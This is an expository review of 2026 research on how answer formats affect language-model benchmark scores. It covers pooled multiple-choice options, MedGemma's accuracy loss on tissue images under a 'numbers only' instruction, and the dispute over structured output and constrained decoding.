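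How much the options reveal by themselves depends on their wording. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law examinations, the four-option questions offer answers such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Given only the options, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The numerical options in AtmosSci-Bench probably also reveal little by themselves, but a model can still compare them with its own result.

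### Pooling the options of several questions

A benchmark can make elimination harder and still use multiple choice. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined the options from several questions about the same passage, image, video or topic into one list. The model had to match each question to an answer and could use each option only once. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 entries, and the chance of guessing all five answers falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1.9 million.

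All 18 models scored lower on every benchmark they were tested on in this form. The table shows some results on identical questions, with the ordinary score first, then the pooled score. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA test academic knowledge.

| Model | QuALITY | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% / 92.3% | 89.8% / 88.6% | 88.7% / 81.2% |
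| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% / 74.6% | 72.5% / 51.8% | 51.1% / 37.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% / 56.2% | 76.5% / 68.7% | 65.5% / 50.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% / 58.3% | 42.4% / 31.2% | 31.1% / 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% / 46.7% | 42.6% / 25.0% | 31.6% / 23.4% |

The models' ranking stayed mostly the same on text, with a correlation between the two orders of 0.87 to 0.97 on the four English benchmarks. The correlation was lower on images and video, at 0.65 to 0.82. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b fell behind Gemma 3 12B. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 26B dropped from fourth of eleven to sixth, and on an image benchmark one model fell from fourth of nine to last.

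Eltahir and colleagues call the lost accuracy "elimination credit", the marks a model earned by ruling out the few wrong options written for a question. Part of it comes from guessing, since a blind guess is right one time in four in the ordinary format and one time in twenty in the pool. Correcting both scores for guessing reduces Qwen2.5-7B's loss on QuALITY from 24 points to 17. Some pooled questions may also have a second defensible answer, and a check by other models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions as possible cases.

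The longer, more complicated prompt might also lower accuracy. As a control, the researchers kept the list the same length but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from an unrelated group. Five models averaged 84.2% on this version, compared with 75.8% on ordinary QuALITY questions and 59.6% on pooled ones. The researchers conclude that the pooled format itself does not lower accuracy. But unrelated options are so easy to rule out that they could offset any loss from the format, and the control shows only that the models can handle it. The models also answered with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the drop on pooled questions might be different if they could work through the list.

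### When choosing is the real task

Accuracy on questions with answer options is the right measure when a model's job is to choose from a list, such as deciding whether code is vulnerable or sending a message to one of several departments. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions with and without options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the options were removed. They left out PubMedQA, a benchmark that asks whether a study's abstract supports a claim, because "yes", "no" or "maybe" is already the full answer. The open format may not be fairer for the other medical questions either, because a question written for four options can have several reasonable answers without them, and the judge model compared each reply with only one.

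If an application chooses from a list, its test should offer the same kind of list. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) examined a small model built to choose among written options and measured its accuracy on lists of 2 to 35 options. Accuracy depended on list length, and the size of the effect varied between models, so a score on four options may not predict well how accurately a system chooses among 24.

Results also depend on whether the right answer is always on the list. When Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five correct answers from each QuALITY pool and allowed "none" in the instructions, Qwen3-32B still chose an option for 99% of the questions that no longer had a right one. That figure fell to 52% when the same questions were asked in the ordinary format, with "none of these" printed among the options. However, the model also chose "none of these" for 11% of the questions whose answer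 was present, up from zero. As in the logic tests, how often a model abstains depends on how the prompt lets it abstain.

An option score can work for comparing models even when the real task is open. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on questions about the day's news. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, but the models ranked in the same order in both formats. The ranking doesn't always hold, as the reversal of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash on AtmosSci-Bench shows. Raman and colleagues found that option scores tracked open answers well when a model had to finish reasoning before it saw the options and then reply with a single letter. This keeps grading simple and prevents the model from working backwards from the options. The restriction is harder to enforce on models that always reason before answering, because they can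 resume reasoning once they see the options.

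## Classifying tissue images under a "numbers only" instruction

Prompts that demand a bare answer often also tell the model not to explain it, so that a program can read the reply easily. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, found that such an instruction cut a model's accuracy on tissue images by about 19 percentage points. The lost points came from well-formed answers that named the wrong tissue, so changing how unreadable answers are scored could not have recovered them.

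### Three probabilities or nine

The study's main model was MedGemma-27b-it, an open medical model from Google that takes images as well as text. Sinhal and colleagues showed it small image patches of colorectal tissue and asked it to sort them into nine classes, including fat, mucus, smooth muscle, tumour and empty background. The validation set has 10,004 patches, and the external set, from other patients, has 7,180. They changed only the end of the prompt and kept the images, class descriptions and text-generation settings the same.

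One prompt asked for the three most likely classes in order, each with a probability. Another asked for a probability for each of the nine classes. The class with the highest probability counted as the model's answer under both prompts. Among readable answers, accuracy was 38.2% on the validation set and 42.2% on the external set when the model ranked three classes, but 22.2% and 27.2% when it gave nine probabilities. Random guessing would score 11.1%. On the patches where both prompts produced a readable answer, accuracy with nine probabilities was 14.8 points lower on the validation set (95% interval 13.5 to 15.9) and 13.4 points lower on the external set (12.0 to 14.8).

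Asking for three ranked labels with probabilities, instead of a single label, lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on the validation set but raised it by 6.9 points on the external set. Accuracy was much lower on both sets when the prompt asked for nine probabilities. The paper describes accuracy as falling with each increase in what the prompt requests, but this is true only of the validation set.

### Why unreadable answers do not explain the loss

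The nine-probability prompt produced 764 unreadable answers on the validation set (7.6%) and 554 on the external set (7.7%). In 718 and 546 of these, respectively, the model listed all nine classes in the requested order and gave each a probability of 0.00. In the rest, the probabilities did not add up to 1, and rescaling them would have made the answers readable. The top-three prompt failed 77 and 27 times, always because the model named "Inflammation", which is not one of the nine classes.

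A program that checked only for nine lines would have accepted the zeros. It would then have recorded the first class in the list, because functions that find the largest value usually return the first one in a tie.

The table compares the two prompts, counting every unreadable answer as an error. The last row is calculated from the published figures, with every uncertainty resolved in favor of the nine-probability prompt.

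| | Validation set | External set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, top three | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Accuracy, nine probabilities | 20.5% | 25.1% |
| Loss, all patches | 17.3 points | 16.9 points |
| Loss, patches where both answers were readable | 14.8 points | 13.4 points |
| Accuracy, nine probabilities, if every unreadable answer had been correct | 28.2% | 32.8% |

Even if all the unreadable answers had been correct, the nine-probability prompt would have stayed more than 9 points behind. Conservative scoring widens the gap because the model did well on the patches with unreadable answers when it ranked three classes instead. The counts imply that it then got at least 50% of them right in the validation set and 59% in the external set, compared with its averages of 38% and 42%. Valid-only scoring therefore leaves out some of the patches where the nine-probability prompt lowered accuracy most.

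Most of the unreadable answers were for fat and background patches. In the validation set, the model gave unreadable answers on 46% of fat patches and 17% of background patches. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same model and images, lists the number of patches in each class. Based on those counts, fat and background account for about 86% of the unreadable answers in the validation set and 94% in the external set.

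### A second difference between the prompts

The 14.8-point comparison could not isolate the cause of the loss, because the prompts' closing lines also differed. Under the top-three prompt, the model had to respond in exactly the given format "and nothing else". Under the nine-probability prompt, it could not add "commentary, reasoning, a chosen answer" or any other text. The first entry in a ranked list is a chosen answer, so the top-three prompt required what the other one banned. The model might have done worse because it had to write nine probabilities, because of the ban, or for both reasons.

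Sinhal and colleagues at first described the two prompts as differing only in the requested format. They now advise researchers who compare prompts to print the differences and account for every line.

To separate the two explanations, they wrote a third prompt that asked for nine probabilities but used the closing line of the top-three prompt. They tested this open nine-class prompt on 1,800 patches from each set, 200 per class, and raised the reply limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens. They also reran the prompt that included the ban, using the higher limit. The table gives changes in accuracy among patches where both prompts produced a readable answer, with 95% intervals.

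| Change to the prompt | Validation set | External set |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ban, still asking for nine probabilities | +18.8 points (16.2 to 21.3) | +19.1 points (16.5 to 21.8) |
| Ask for three classes instead of nine, with no ban | −0.1 points (−3.0 to 2.8) | −2.1 points (−4.9 to 0.7) |

Without the ban, the model was right on 38.2% and 39.9% of its readable answers, about the same as with the top-three prompt. The number of classes had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the intervals include a drop of up to 2.8 points on the validation set.

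The open prompt, which asked for nine probabilities, produced unreadable replies about 14% of the time, compared with about 1% for the top-three prompt. When unreadable replies count as errors, the open prompt scores 5.4 and 4.8 points below the top-three prompt, and the "numbers only" instruction lowers the scores by a further 16.4 and 15.9 points. These losses can be added because they cover the same 1,800 patches. The instruction accounts for about three-quarters of the total loss, and the request for nine probabilities accounts for the rest.

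### How a 256-token limit would have reversed the result

Without the ban, the model discussed each class in prose before giving any probabilities. It used about 480 tokens per reply on the validation set, compared with 86 under the ban and 37 for a ranked list of three. At the original limit of 256 tokens, 1,626 of the 1,800 replies on the validation set and 1,573 on the external set were cut off, most before the model had finished its list. Only 10% of replies on the validation set and 13% on the external set were readable.

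At the 256-token limit, the open prompt would have scored at most 10% and 13% if unreadable answers were counted as errors, below the model's 17% and 19% under the ban. A researcher who tested only at that limit could have concluded that the ban helped.

Valid-only scoring would not have solved the problem, because it would have kept only the few patches on which the model happened to answer briefly. On those patches, the top-three prompt scored 7.8 points lower than the open prompt in the validation set and 2.6 points higher in the external set, and both intervals include zero. Under the prompt with the ban, the model still used 86 tokens when the limit was raised, and its accuracy stayed about the same, so the lower limit had not been cutting its answers short.

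### What the ban removed

The control removed the bans on commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer all at once, so it can't show which ban lowered accuracy. Sinhal and colleagues suspect the ban on reasoning, because the model wrote at length once it was allowed to. But the top-three replies were just as accurate and averaged only 37 tokens, too few for written reasoning, so the model doesn't need written reasoning to reach this accuracy. It may need to either reason or commit to an answer first, and the bans prevented both. The researchers propose testing this next with a prompt that allows reasoning but still forbids a chosen answer.

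With the "numbers only" instruction, 81% of the model's readable answers on the validation subset were the same class, and it never predicted two of the nine classes. With the open prompt, the most common class received 21%. The study does not report F1, but these figures limit how high it could be. Each class has 200 patches in the subset, and the model predicted the most common class about 1,350 times under the instruction, so the F1 for that class can't be above 26%. The two classes it never predicted have an F1 of zero.

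The answers also looked confident. Two or more classes tied for the highest probability in only 0.2% of readable replies, and no reply spread its probability evenly across the classes. A user would have seen valid lists with a clear favourite and no sign that the format had affected the result.

The study's estimate of how much the class descriptions matter has a flaw similar to the original comparison's. With a ranked list of three answers, accuracy on the validation subset fell from 38.7% to 20.8% when the researchers left the descriptions out, and they attribute the whole drop to the missing descriptions. But the prompt without descriptions was also the only one of the two that forbade commentary and reasoning, so some of the 18-point drop may be another effect of banning them.

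### Blank images

To find out what triggered the rows of zeros, Sinhal and colleagues replaced the tissue with a plain grey square. Under the ban, the model returned nine zeros on all 1,800 calls. With the top-three prompt, it nearly always answered background 70%, fat 20% and debris 10%, a sensible guess for an empty slide. With the open nine-class prompt, it never returned nine zeros, and 80% of its answers were readable. The 1,800 requests for each prompt were identical, so each result is closer to one repeated observation than to 1,800 separate tests.

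Random coloured noise contains no more information about tissue than a grey square, yet under the ban the model gave a readable answer to 99.9% of the noise images. The zeros therefore seem to occur only when the ban is combined with an image without visible texture. This fits the failures on real patches, since fat and background are the two classes with the least texture.

Nine zeros in response to a grey square could be a reasonable way to say that none of the classes fits, which would make the answer more like an abstention than a formatting error. The same answer for a real patch of fat is wrong, and the model can recognise fat. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, ran MedGemma-27B on their own server with patches from the same collection as the validation set. They asked the model whether each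 class was the main tissue in a patch and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next token.

AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen patch of the class in question scores higher than a randomly chosen patch of any other class. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.97 for fat and 0.93 for background. When the model had to write a probability as a number, with no other text, AUROC fell to 0.83 for fat and 0.50 for background. The average over all nine classes was 0.78 for token probabilities and 0.64 for written numbers.

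The two prompts in that test were worded slightly differently, and neither asked for a full list of classes. The results still show that the model can have useful information about a patch and fail to express it in a written number. It is therefore unlikely that the zeros on fat and background occurred because the model could not tell these classes apart.

### Three other models lost much less

Sinhal and colleagues tested three more models on the top-three prompt and the nine-probability prompt with the ban. The table counts unreadable answers as errors.

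| Model | Top three, validation | Nine with ban, validation | Loss, validation | Loss, external | Unreadable with ban, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 34.2% | 30.0% | 4.2 points | 5.3 points | 0.2% |
| MedGemma-27b-it | 38.3% | 16.9% | 21.4 points | 20.5 points | 7.4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 39.4% | 35.6% | 3.9 points | 2.8 points | 0.7% |
| Gemma-4-31b-it | 57.3% | 54.5% | 2.8 points | 2.3 points | 0.9% |

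All eight losses are statistically significant, but only MedGemma's are large. This does not fit Fan's proposal, based on text tasks, that strict formats mainly hurt models near the limit of their ability. MedGemma and Mistral-Small were about equally accurate with the top-three prompt, but MedGemma's loss was 5.5 times Mistral-Small's on the validation set and 7.4 times on the external set.

MedGemma is the only one of the four models with extra medical training. Google built it from Gemma 3, which lost only about 5 points. The medical training may have made MedGemma more sensitive to the ban, but this is a guess because the test included only one medical model. The other models did not receive the open prompt either, so their small losses could come from the ban or from the nine probabilities.

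### Confidence in the first token

A model that is right four times in ten could still be useful if its confidence showed which answers a specialist should check. To test this, Sinhal and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence, removed the least confident ones step by step, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. They then subtracted the average they got when removing answers in random order.

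With the ban in place, ranking answers by the model's written probabilities was no better than ordering them at random on either set. With the top-three prompt, ranking by written probabilities raised average accuracy by 4.9 points on the validation set and 13.4 on the external set. In the same replies, the server also returned the five most probable tokens at the start of the model's answer. The more evenly the probability was spread over these tokens, the less certain the model seemed to be. Ranking the answers by this spread raised average accuracy more, by 18.2 and 17.8 points, without further queries.

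In the companion study, Sinhal and colleagues found a less reliable signal when the same model had to give a single label. They ranked answers by the token probability of the chosen class, using a sample of about 2,000 patches from each set. This beat a random order by 4.9 points on the validation sample but was 5.6 points worse than random on the external one. Smooth muscle was the model's most confident label and its least accurate. The model gave that label to 57.5% of the external patches, with an average probability of 94%, and was right on 13% of them.

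The two studies used different prompts and formulas, so it is unclear which caused the disagreement. Token probabilities, like probabilities the model writes out, need testing with the exact prompt that will be used.

A model can strongly favor one label and still assign probabilities that rank the cases well. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) had a smaller MedGemma model grade how badly movement had blurred brain scans. It answered "severe" for 93% of the scans, although only 45% were severe. Yet its probabilities ranked the scans better than those of the four other models tested, with an AUROC of 0.82. Sinhal and colleagues' first-token results come from the top-three prompt, so they don't show whether the probabilities still ranked the images well when the ban pushed 81% of the answers into one class.

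### What the researchers had planned

Sinhal and colleagues originally registered a main measure based on the nine-class probabilities, before they collected data. They then ran six prompts on a pilot of 100 patches. The prompts that asked for nine probabilities and told the model not to choose an answer scored between 11% and 18%, while the top-three prompt with class descriptions scored 40%. They made the top-three format their main one, kept the nine-class format as a control, and recorded the change before the full runs.

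The gap between the two prompts was 22 points in the 100-patch pilot and about 20 points on the 1,800 validation patches, which had the same balance of classes. Choosing a format because it did well in a small pilot could make it look better than it is, but the similar gap on the larger set suggests that luck played little part.

The main tests fixed in advance concern confidence rather than accuracy. Twelve of them compare ways of measuring confidence with baselines that send five differently worded prompts for each patch. A related set tests whether each measure beats a random order, and the written probabilities under the ban do not. The 14.8-point and 13.4-point losses, the comparison of four models and the blank-image test are exploratory.

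The test of the open prompt had its own plan, which required at least half of the answers to be readable and included a comparison of three classes with nine at the 256-token limit. Only about a tenth of the open prompt's answers were readable at that limit, so the researchers used the 1,024-token replies instead and reported the change.

The published intervals are too narrow because they treat every patch as independent, although many come from the same slide. According to the companion study, the validation patches come from 86 slides and the external ones from only 25, and a correlation of about 0.1 between patches from the same slide is plausible. That would make the intervals for the original losses roughly three times as wide on the validation set and five times as wide on the external set, but both would still exclude zero.

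The external set is also a weaker second test than the paper's phrase "two-center evaluation" suggests. Its patients are different, but according to the companion study, their samples came from a Heidelberg tissue bank that also supplied part of the validation collection.

All the replies came through one server at the University of Florida, so a problem specific to that installation could have contributed to the zeros or to the loss. The server does not report which version of a model it is running. In the companion study, two runs of the same prompt disagreed on 3.0% of 1,800 validation patches and on none of 1,800 external ones, which is far too little variation to explain a 19-point change. Wienholt and colleagues' results from another server support the idea that bare numbers convey MedGemma's judgement poorly, but their study did not test the ban.

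The study includes no reasoning models. The researchers tried one, but it needed more than 1,000 tokens per reply and returned nothing within the 256-token limit. A ban on written reasoning might harm such a model less if it could still reason before the visible reply.

The wording may matter too. In the companion study, Sinhal and colleagues reworded the single-label prompt in four ways without changing its content. Accuracy ranged from 34.4% to 45.1% on the validation set and from 34.9% to 50.2% on the external set. The lowest validation score was partly a format failure, because the model answered that version with a list of classes on 506 of 1,800 patches. The effect of the ban is larger than either range, but the main evidence for it comes from one wording tested on one model. Two other nine-class prompts in the pilot also forbade a chosen answer, and the model gave 98% or 99% of its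 answers to a single class on each.

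## Asking for a format and enforcing it: the dispute over structured output

The "numbers only" line that lowered MedGemma's score by about 19 points only requested a format, so the model could still have answered in another one. A developer can also enforce a format through constrained decoding. Researchers have argued since 2024 over whether enforcement makes models less accurate. The newest studies attribute most of the losses to the wording of the prompt and to a lack of room for reasoning. When the answer is a short label, enforcement itself usually has little effect on accuracy.

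### How a mask turns "It depends" into a label

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software either samples a token in proportion to these probabilities or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). Before this selection, constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero (masking) and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again (renormalisation).

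Suppose a model has to answer a yes/no question and its first token has these invented probabilities:

| First token | Model's probability | After the mask | After renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| "No" | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| "It" (as in "It depends") | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Under greedy decoding, the free model writes "It depends" and the masked model writes "Yes". The mask divides the blocked probability between "Yes" and "No" in their existing ratio of 3 to 2, regardless of how the blocked answers would have ended. If four in five of the "It depends" replies had ended with "so on balance, no", the free model would have reached "no" more often than "yes", but the masked model would still answer "Yes". For one-token labels, masking gives the same answer as comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, the method in the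 lm-evaluation-harness example.

When labels are longer than one token, masking can favour a label that the model gave a lower probability. Suppose the allowed labels are "supported" and "not supported", and a model gives "supported" a probability of 0.20, "not supported" 0.05 and the forbidden answer "not enough information" 0.45. The first token "not" then has a probability of 0.50, and the mask allows it because it can begin "not supported". Renormalisation raises its probability to 0.71, and the only word allowed after it is "supported". The output is therefore "not supported" 71% of the time, although the model gave "supported" four times as much probability. A developer with a short list of labels can avoid this by computing and comparing the probabilities of the complete labels.

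A request such as "answer yes or no only" changes the probabilities of the model's answers but does not make any answer impossible. Many providers also offer a "JSON mode", which is meant to guarantee valid JSON but does not by itself restrict the value inside to the allowed labels.

### The 2024 study and the objections to it

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute. It compared free text with requested formats and with JSON mode on five models, using nine versions of each prompt. On reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally lowered accuracy. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of four names, it scored 56.7% in free text, 25.2% when asked for JSON and 1.8% in JSON mode. In JSON mode, every reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before reasoning.

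On classification tasks, the effect was mostly the opposite. Asking for JSON raised accuracy by 11 to 30 percentage points on DDXPlus, a medical test with 49 possible diseases. The table shows the three models that Tam and colleagues also ran in JSON mode. Each cell gives the percent accuracy in free text, with JSON requested, and in JSON mode, in that order.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLaMA 3 8B |
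|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, 49 diseases | 41.6 / 60.3 / 84.9 | 44.1 / 55.5 / 51.9 | 12.0 / 23.4 / 22.6 |
| MultiFin, 5 financial topics | 63.5 / 65.2 / 66.8 | 63.0 / 64.0 / 66.0 | 60.3 / 57.7 / 54.8 |
| Sports, plausible or not | 79.9 / 78.9 / 77.8 | 67.2 / 80.0 / 76.8 | 69.5 / 73.4 / 72.1 |
| Task 280, stereotypes | 68.6 / 70.3 / 67.2 | 72.7 / 70.6 / 78.1 | 65.3 / 39.5 / 74.6 |

DDXPlus, the test with the most labels, was the only one on which all five models scored higher when asked for JSON. Tam and colleagues suggest that a format narrows the choice of answers, and that free text can introduce distractions and parsing errors. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that are easier to parse rather than from better diagnosis. On the two-label sports test, asking for JSON changed the accuracy of four of the five models by less than 4 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 13 points, but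 its free-text accuracy had a standard deviation of 27 points across the nine prompts.

Tam and colleagues argue that parsing failures were not the main cause of the accuracy losses. Only 0.15% of LLaMA's JSON replies on the last-letter task failed to parse, yet its accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 70.1% in free text. Parsing failures do seem to explain other results. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86.5% to 23.4% with JSON, and 60% of those replies failed to parse. On the medical test, it scored 52.0% with JSON but 6.9% with YAML, a similar data format, and 87% of its YAML replies failed to parse.

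Kurt published the sharpest objections in *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Kurt pointed out that the prompts for free text and for JSON mode differed in more than format. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON, explaining what the tool was or naming the fields to fill in.

Kurt also questioned the use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract answers from free text. On one set of saved replies to the last-letter task, a strict search pattern gave an accuracy of 35%, the second model 57%, and looser patterns 61%. Free-text answers were thus extracted leniently, which made their scores hard to compare with those of formats that had to parse.

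Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on LLaMA 3 8B with rewritten prompts. Accuracy was 78% with an enforced structure and 77% without it on school mathematics, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on tracking shuffled objects. This is good evidence that the collapse to below 10% on last letters came from the set-up. It is weaker evidence for Kurt's further conclusion that structure improves performance, because the last-letter test has 150 questions and a 4-point gain is about six questions.

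Tam and colleagues' own test of a newer tool, OpenAI's software for enforcing a full description of the fields, gave broadly similar results. With it, GPT-4o-mini came within 3 points of its free-text accuracy on two reasoning tasks and exceeded it by 3 points on the third.

### Separating the request from the decoder

Finding out where the loss occurs requires keeping the prompt fixed and switching only the mask on and off. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) did this with six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. The four requested formats, which included JSON and XML, each had a field for reasoning and a field for the answer.

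Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect was present without the mask, and in the other three, accuracy fell only with the mask.

These figures use a lenient rule that counts a correct answer even if the reply's format is invalid. Without the mask, 55.7% of replies had a valid format and 57.3% of answers were correct. With it, 92.2% were valid and 55.7% were correct. If correct answers were equally common among valid and invalid replies, a program that rejected invalid ones would have scored the models at about 32% without the mask and 51% with it. Whether the mask appears slightly harmful or very helpful therefore depends on how the benchmark scores invalid replies.

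Most of the loss disappeared when the model first solved the problem with no mention of a format and was then asked, in a second turn, to convert its answer. Compared with a single turn, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. With a single turn, Qwen3-8B scored on average 5 points below its free-text score on science, 8 below on mathematics and 11 below on puzzles. With two turns, the differences were +7, −1 and +1. A faithful conversion cannot make an answer more accurate, so the second turn must sometimes have repaired, completed or replaced the first answer.

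Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing on average when asked for a format. But enforcing a format with a mask could still do serious damage. On mathematics, requesting XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's score by 2.7 points, while enforcing it lowered the score by 59.4. The model's replies shrank to less than half their length, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. These answers had a valid format but contained no solution, so a check for unreadable answers would not have caught them.

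Lee and colleagues chose tasks in which models write out long reasoning, and warn that simpler tasks may show smaller effects. On the science questions, where the answer is one of four letters, 7 of 48 comparisons were significant, partly because the test has only 198 questions.

### Truncation and spare capacity

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about a point on mathematics when Lee and colleagues asked it for JSON. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), the same model lost 36.2 points. Fan's main prompt was far more demanding, running to 1,774 characters and requiring separate fields for understanding the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. To separate the effect of the format from that of the extra demands, Fan also wrote a prompt that asked for the same analysis in prose, with no required format. The table gives average accuracy over three runs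 on 100 hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's loss came from truncation. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of its JSON replies. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens, as in Lee and colleagues' tests, reduced that share to 2% and lifted accuracy to 84.0%. The simpler format probably also helped, since Haiku scored 90.3% in Fan's own test of JSON with a single reasoning field.

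GPT-4o-mini's loss of 28.0 points has a different cause, because none of its replies reached the limit and a higher limit barely changed its score. Fan argues that reasoning and formatting compete for a limited capacity, which strong models have to spare. With a prompt to solve the problem first and write the JSON afterwards, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 37.4% to 56.7% and Haiku's from 54.3% to 82.0%.

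The capacity account fits these results but is hard to test, because nobody can measure spare capacity directly. Accuracy is a poor stand-in, since Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate in free text. Fan points instead to the length of their solutions. On problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Sonnet supposedly has capacity to spare, but when Fan later repeated its detailed JSON test, it scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes this to a change on the provider's servers, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable.

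Two of Fan's variants come closest to requiring a bare label. When the JSON contained only an answer field, GPT-4o's score fell from 56.3% to 17.0%, and adding a reasoning field raised it to 58.7%. When GPT-4o-mini was forced to reply through a function call, it answered without reasoning first and scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text. Fan did not test masks that enforce a grammar token by token, so these losses do not measure the effect of constrained decoding.

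### A proof that enforcement does no harm

In January 2026, *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) warned that constrained decoding can restrict a model's reasoning. In October, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, proved that under certain conditions a mask cannot lower expected accuracy.

The proof follows from renormalisation. Let *P* be the probability that the free model writes the correct answer. At each step along that answer, let *Z* be the total probability of the allowed tokens. The masked model then writes the correct answer with probability

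*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ),

which is at least *P*, because no *Z* is greater than 1. In the example at the start of this section, *Z* is 0.40. If "No" is correct, its probability rises from 0.16 to 0.40. The same holds for greedy decoding. If the free model's answer is already allowed, each of its tokens was the most probable one at its step and remains so after the mask.

The comparison requires the same prompt, the same expected format and the same reasoning text before the answer. At every step, at least one allowed token must have a positive probability. The mask must also permit the correct answer. For a strict improvement, the mask must remove at least one token with a positive probability at some step in generating that answer.

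These conditions hold better in some forced yes/no tasks than in others. Global-Liar and VentiVul satisfy the first condition by design, since every item has one of two labels. A test that includes undetermined logic questions or claims that lack evidence violates it, and a mask that allows only "true" and "false" then reduces the probability of the correct answer to those items to zero.

The expected format is a subtler condition, because a benchmark's parser often accepts answers that its mask blocks. Many models wrap JSON in a code fence, a pair of marker lines that set off code. Nguyen and colleagues count such a reply as a failure, though they acknowledge that this may seem harsh. If a benchmark accepted code fences but its mask did not, the mask would block answers that count as correct, and the proof would no longer apply.

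Their rule also produces some large gains. On school mathematics, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when asked for JSON without a mask, and only 0.2% of those replies could be parsed. It scored 86.7% when a mask enforced JSON and a whole-number answer. The model could already solve most of the problems, since it scored 83.6% when it reasoned in free text and a second model extracted the answer.

The condition that forced-choice tests violate most easily is that both versions of the model share the same reasoning text. If the unconstrained model would reason before answering, a mask that allows only "yes" or "no" from the first token breaks this condition by removing the reasoning. The proof covers cases where the mask starts after the reasoning or where neither version reasons.

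The second assumption almost always holds, because models give nearly every token at least a tiny probability. But the gain may also be tiny. If a model already puts 99.9% of its probability on the two labels, the mask multiplies the chance of a correct answer by only about 1.001.

"No harm" also refers to accuracy when every unreadable answer counts as wrong. In the yes/no example, if "No" is correct, the mask raises the chance of a right answer by 0.24 and the chance of a wrong "Yes" by 0.36. If a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict, a mask can make a system less useful while raising its accuracy. With greedy decoding and the same conditions met, F1 under conservative scoring can't fall either, because the unreadable answers were already errors. F1 can fall if the evaluator had been excluding unreadable answers or counting them as "not positive", since some would become false positives.

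### Why a one-word answer limits what a model can compute

*Constrained Decoding* does not settle what happens when the format removes the reasoning. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved a limit for this case in *CRANE* that applies when the set of allowed outputs is finite, as it is for any list of labels.

To produce one token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add steps that can build on one another. If the model can write out its reasoning, each new token starts another pass that can use the results of earlier ones. A mask that allows only "yes" or "no" limits the model to a single pass.

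Banerjee and colleagues give the example of deciding whether one place on a map of one-way streets can be reached from another. The answer is one word, but finding it may require following a route whose length grows with the map. They prove that a model limited to a finite set of outputs can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can, a class called TC⁰. The route problem is among the hardest in a class called NL. Most theorists believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰, and if so, no such model can solve the route problem for maps of every size, although a suitable model with room for reasoning can.

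The result concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't predict failure on any particular question. One pass may easily be enough for a small map or for the sentiment of a film review. The argument also applies without the mask, because a model that answers in one word because the prompt asks for it also has only one pass. The limit doesn't apply to models that reason in a hidden scratchpad before the mask begins.

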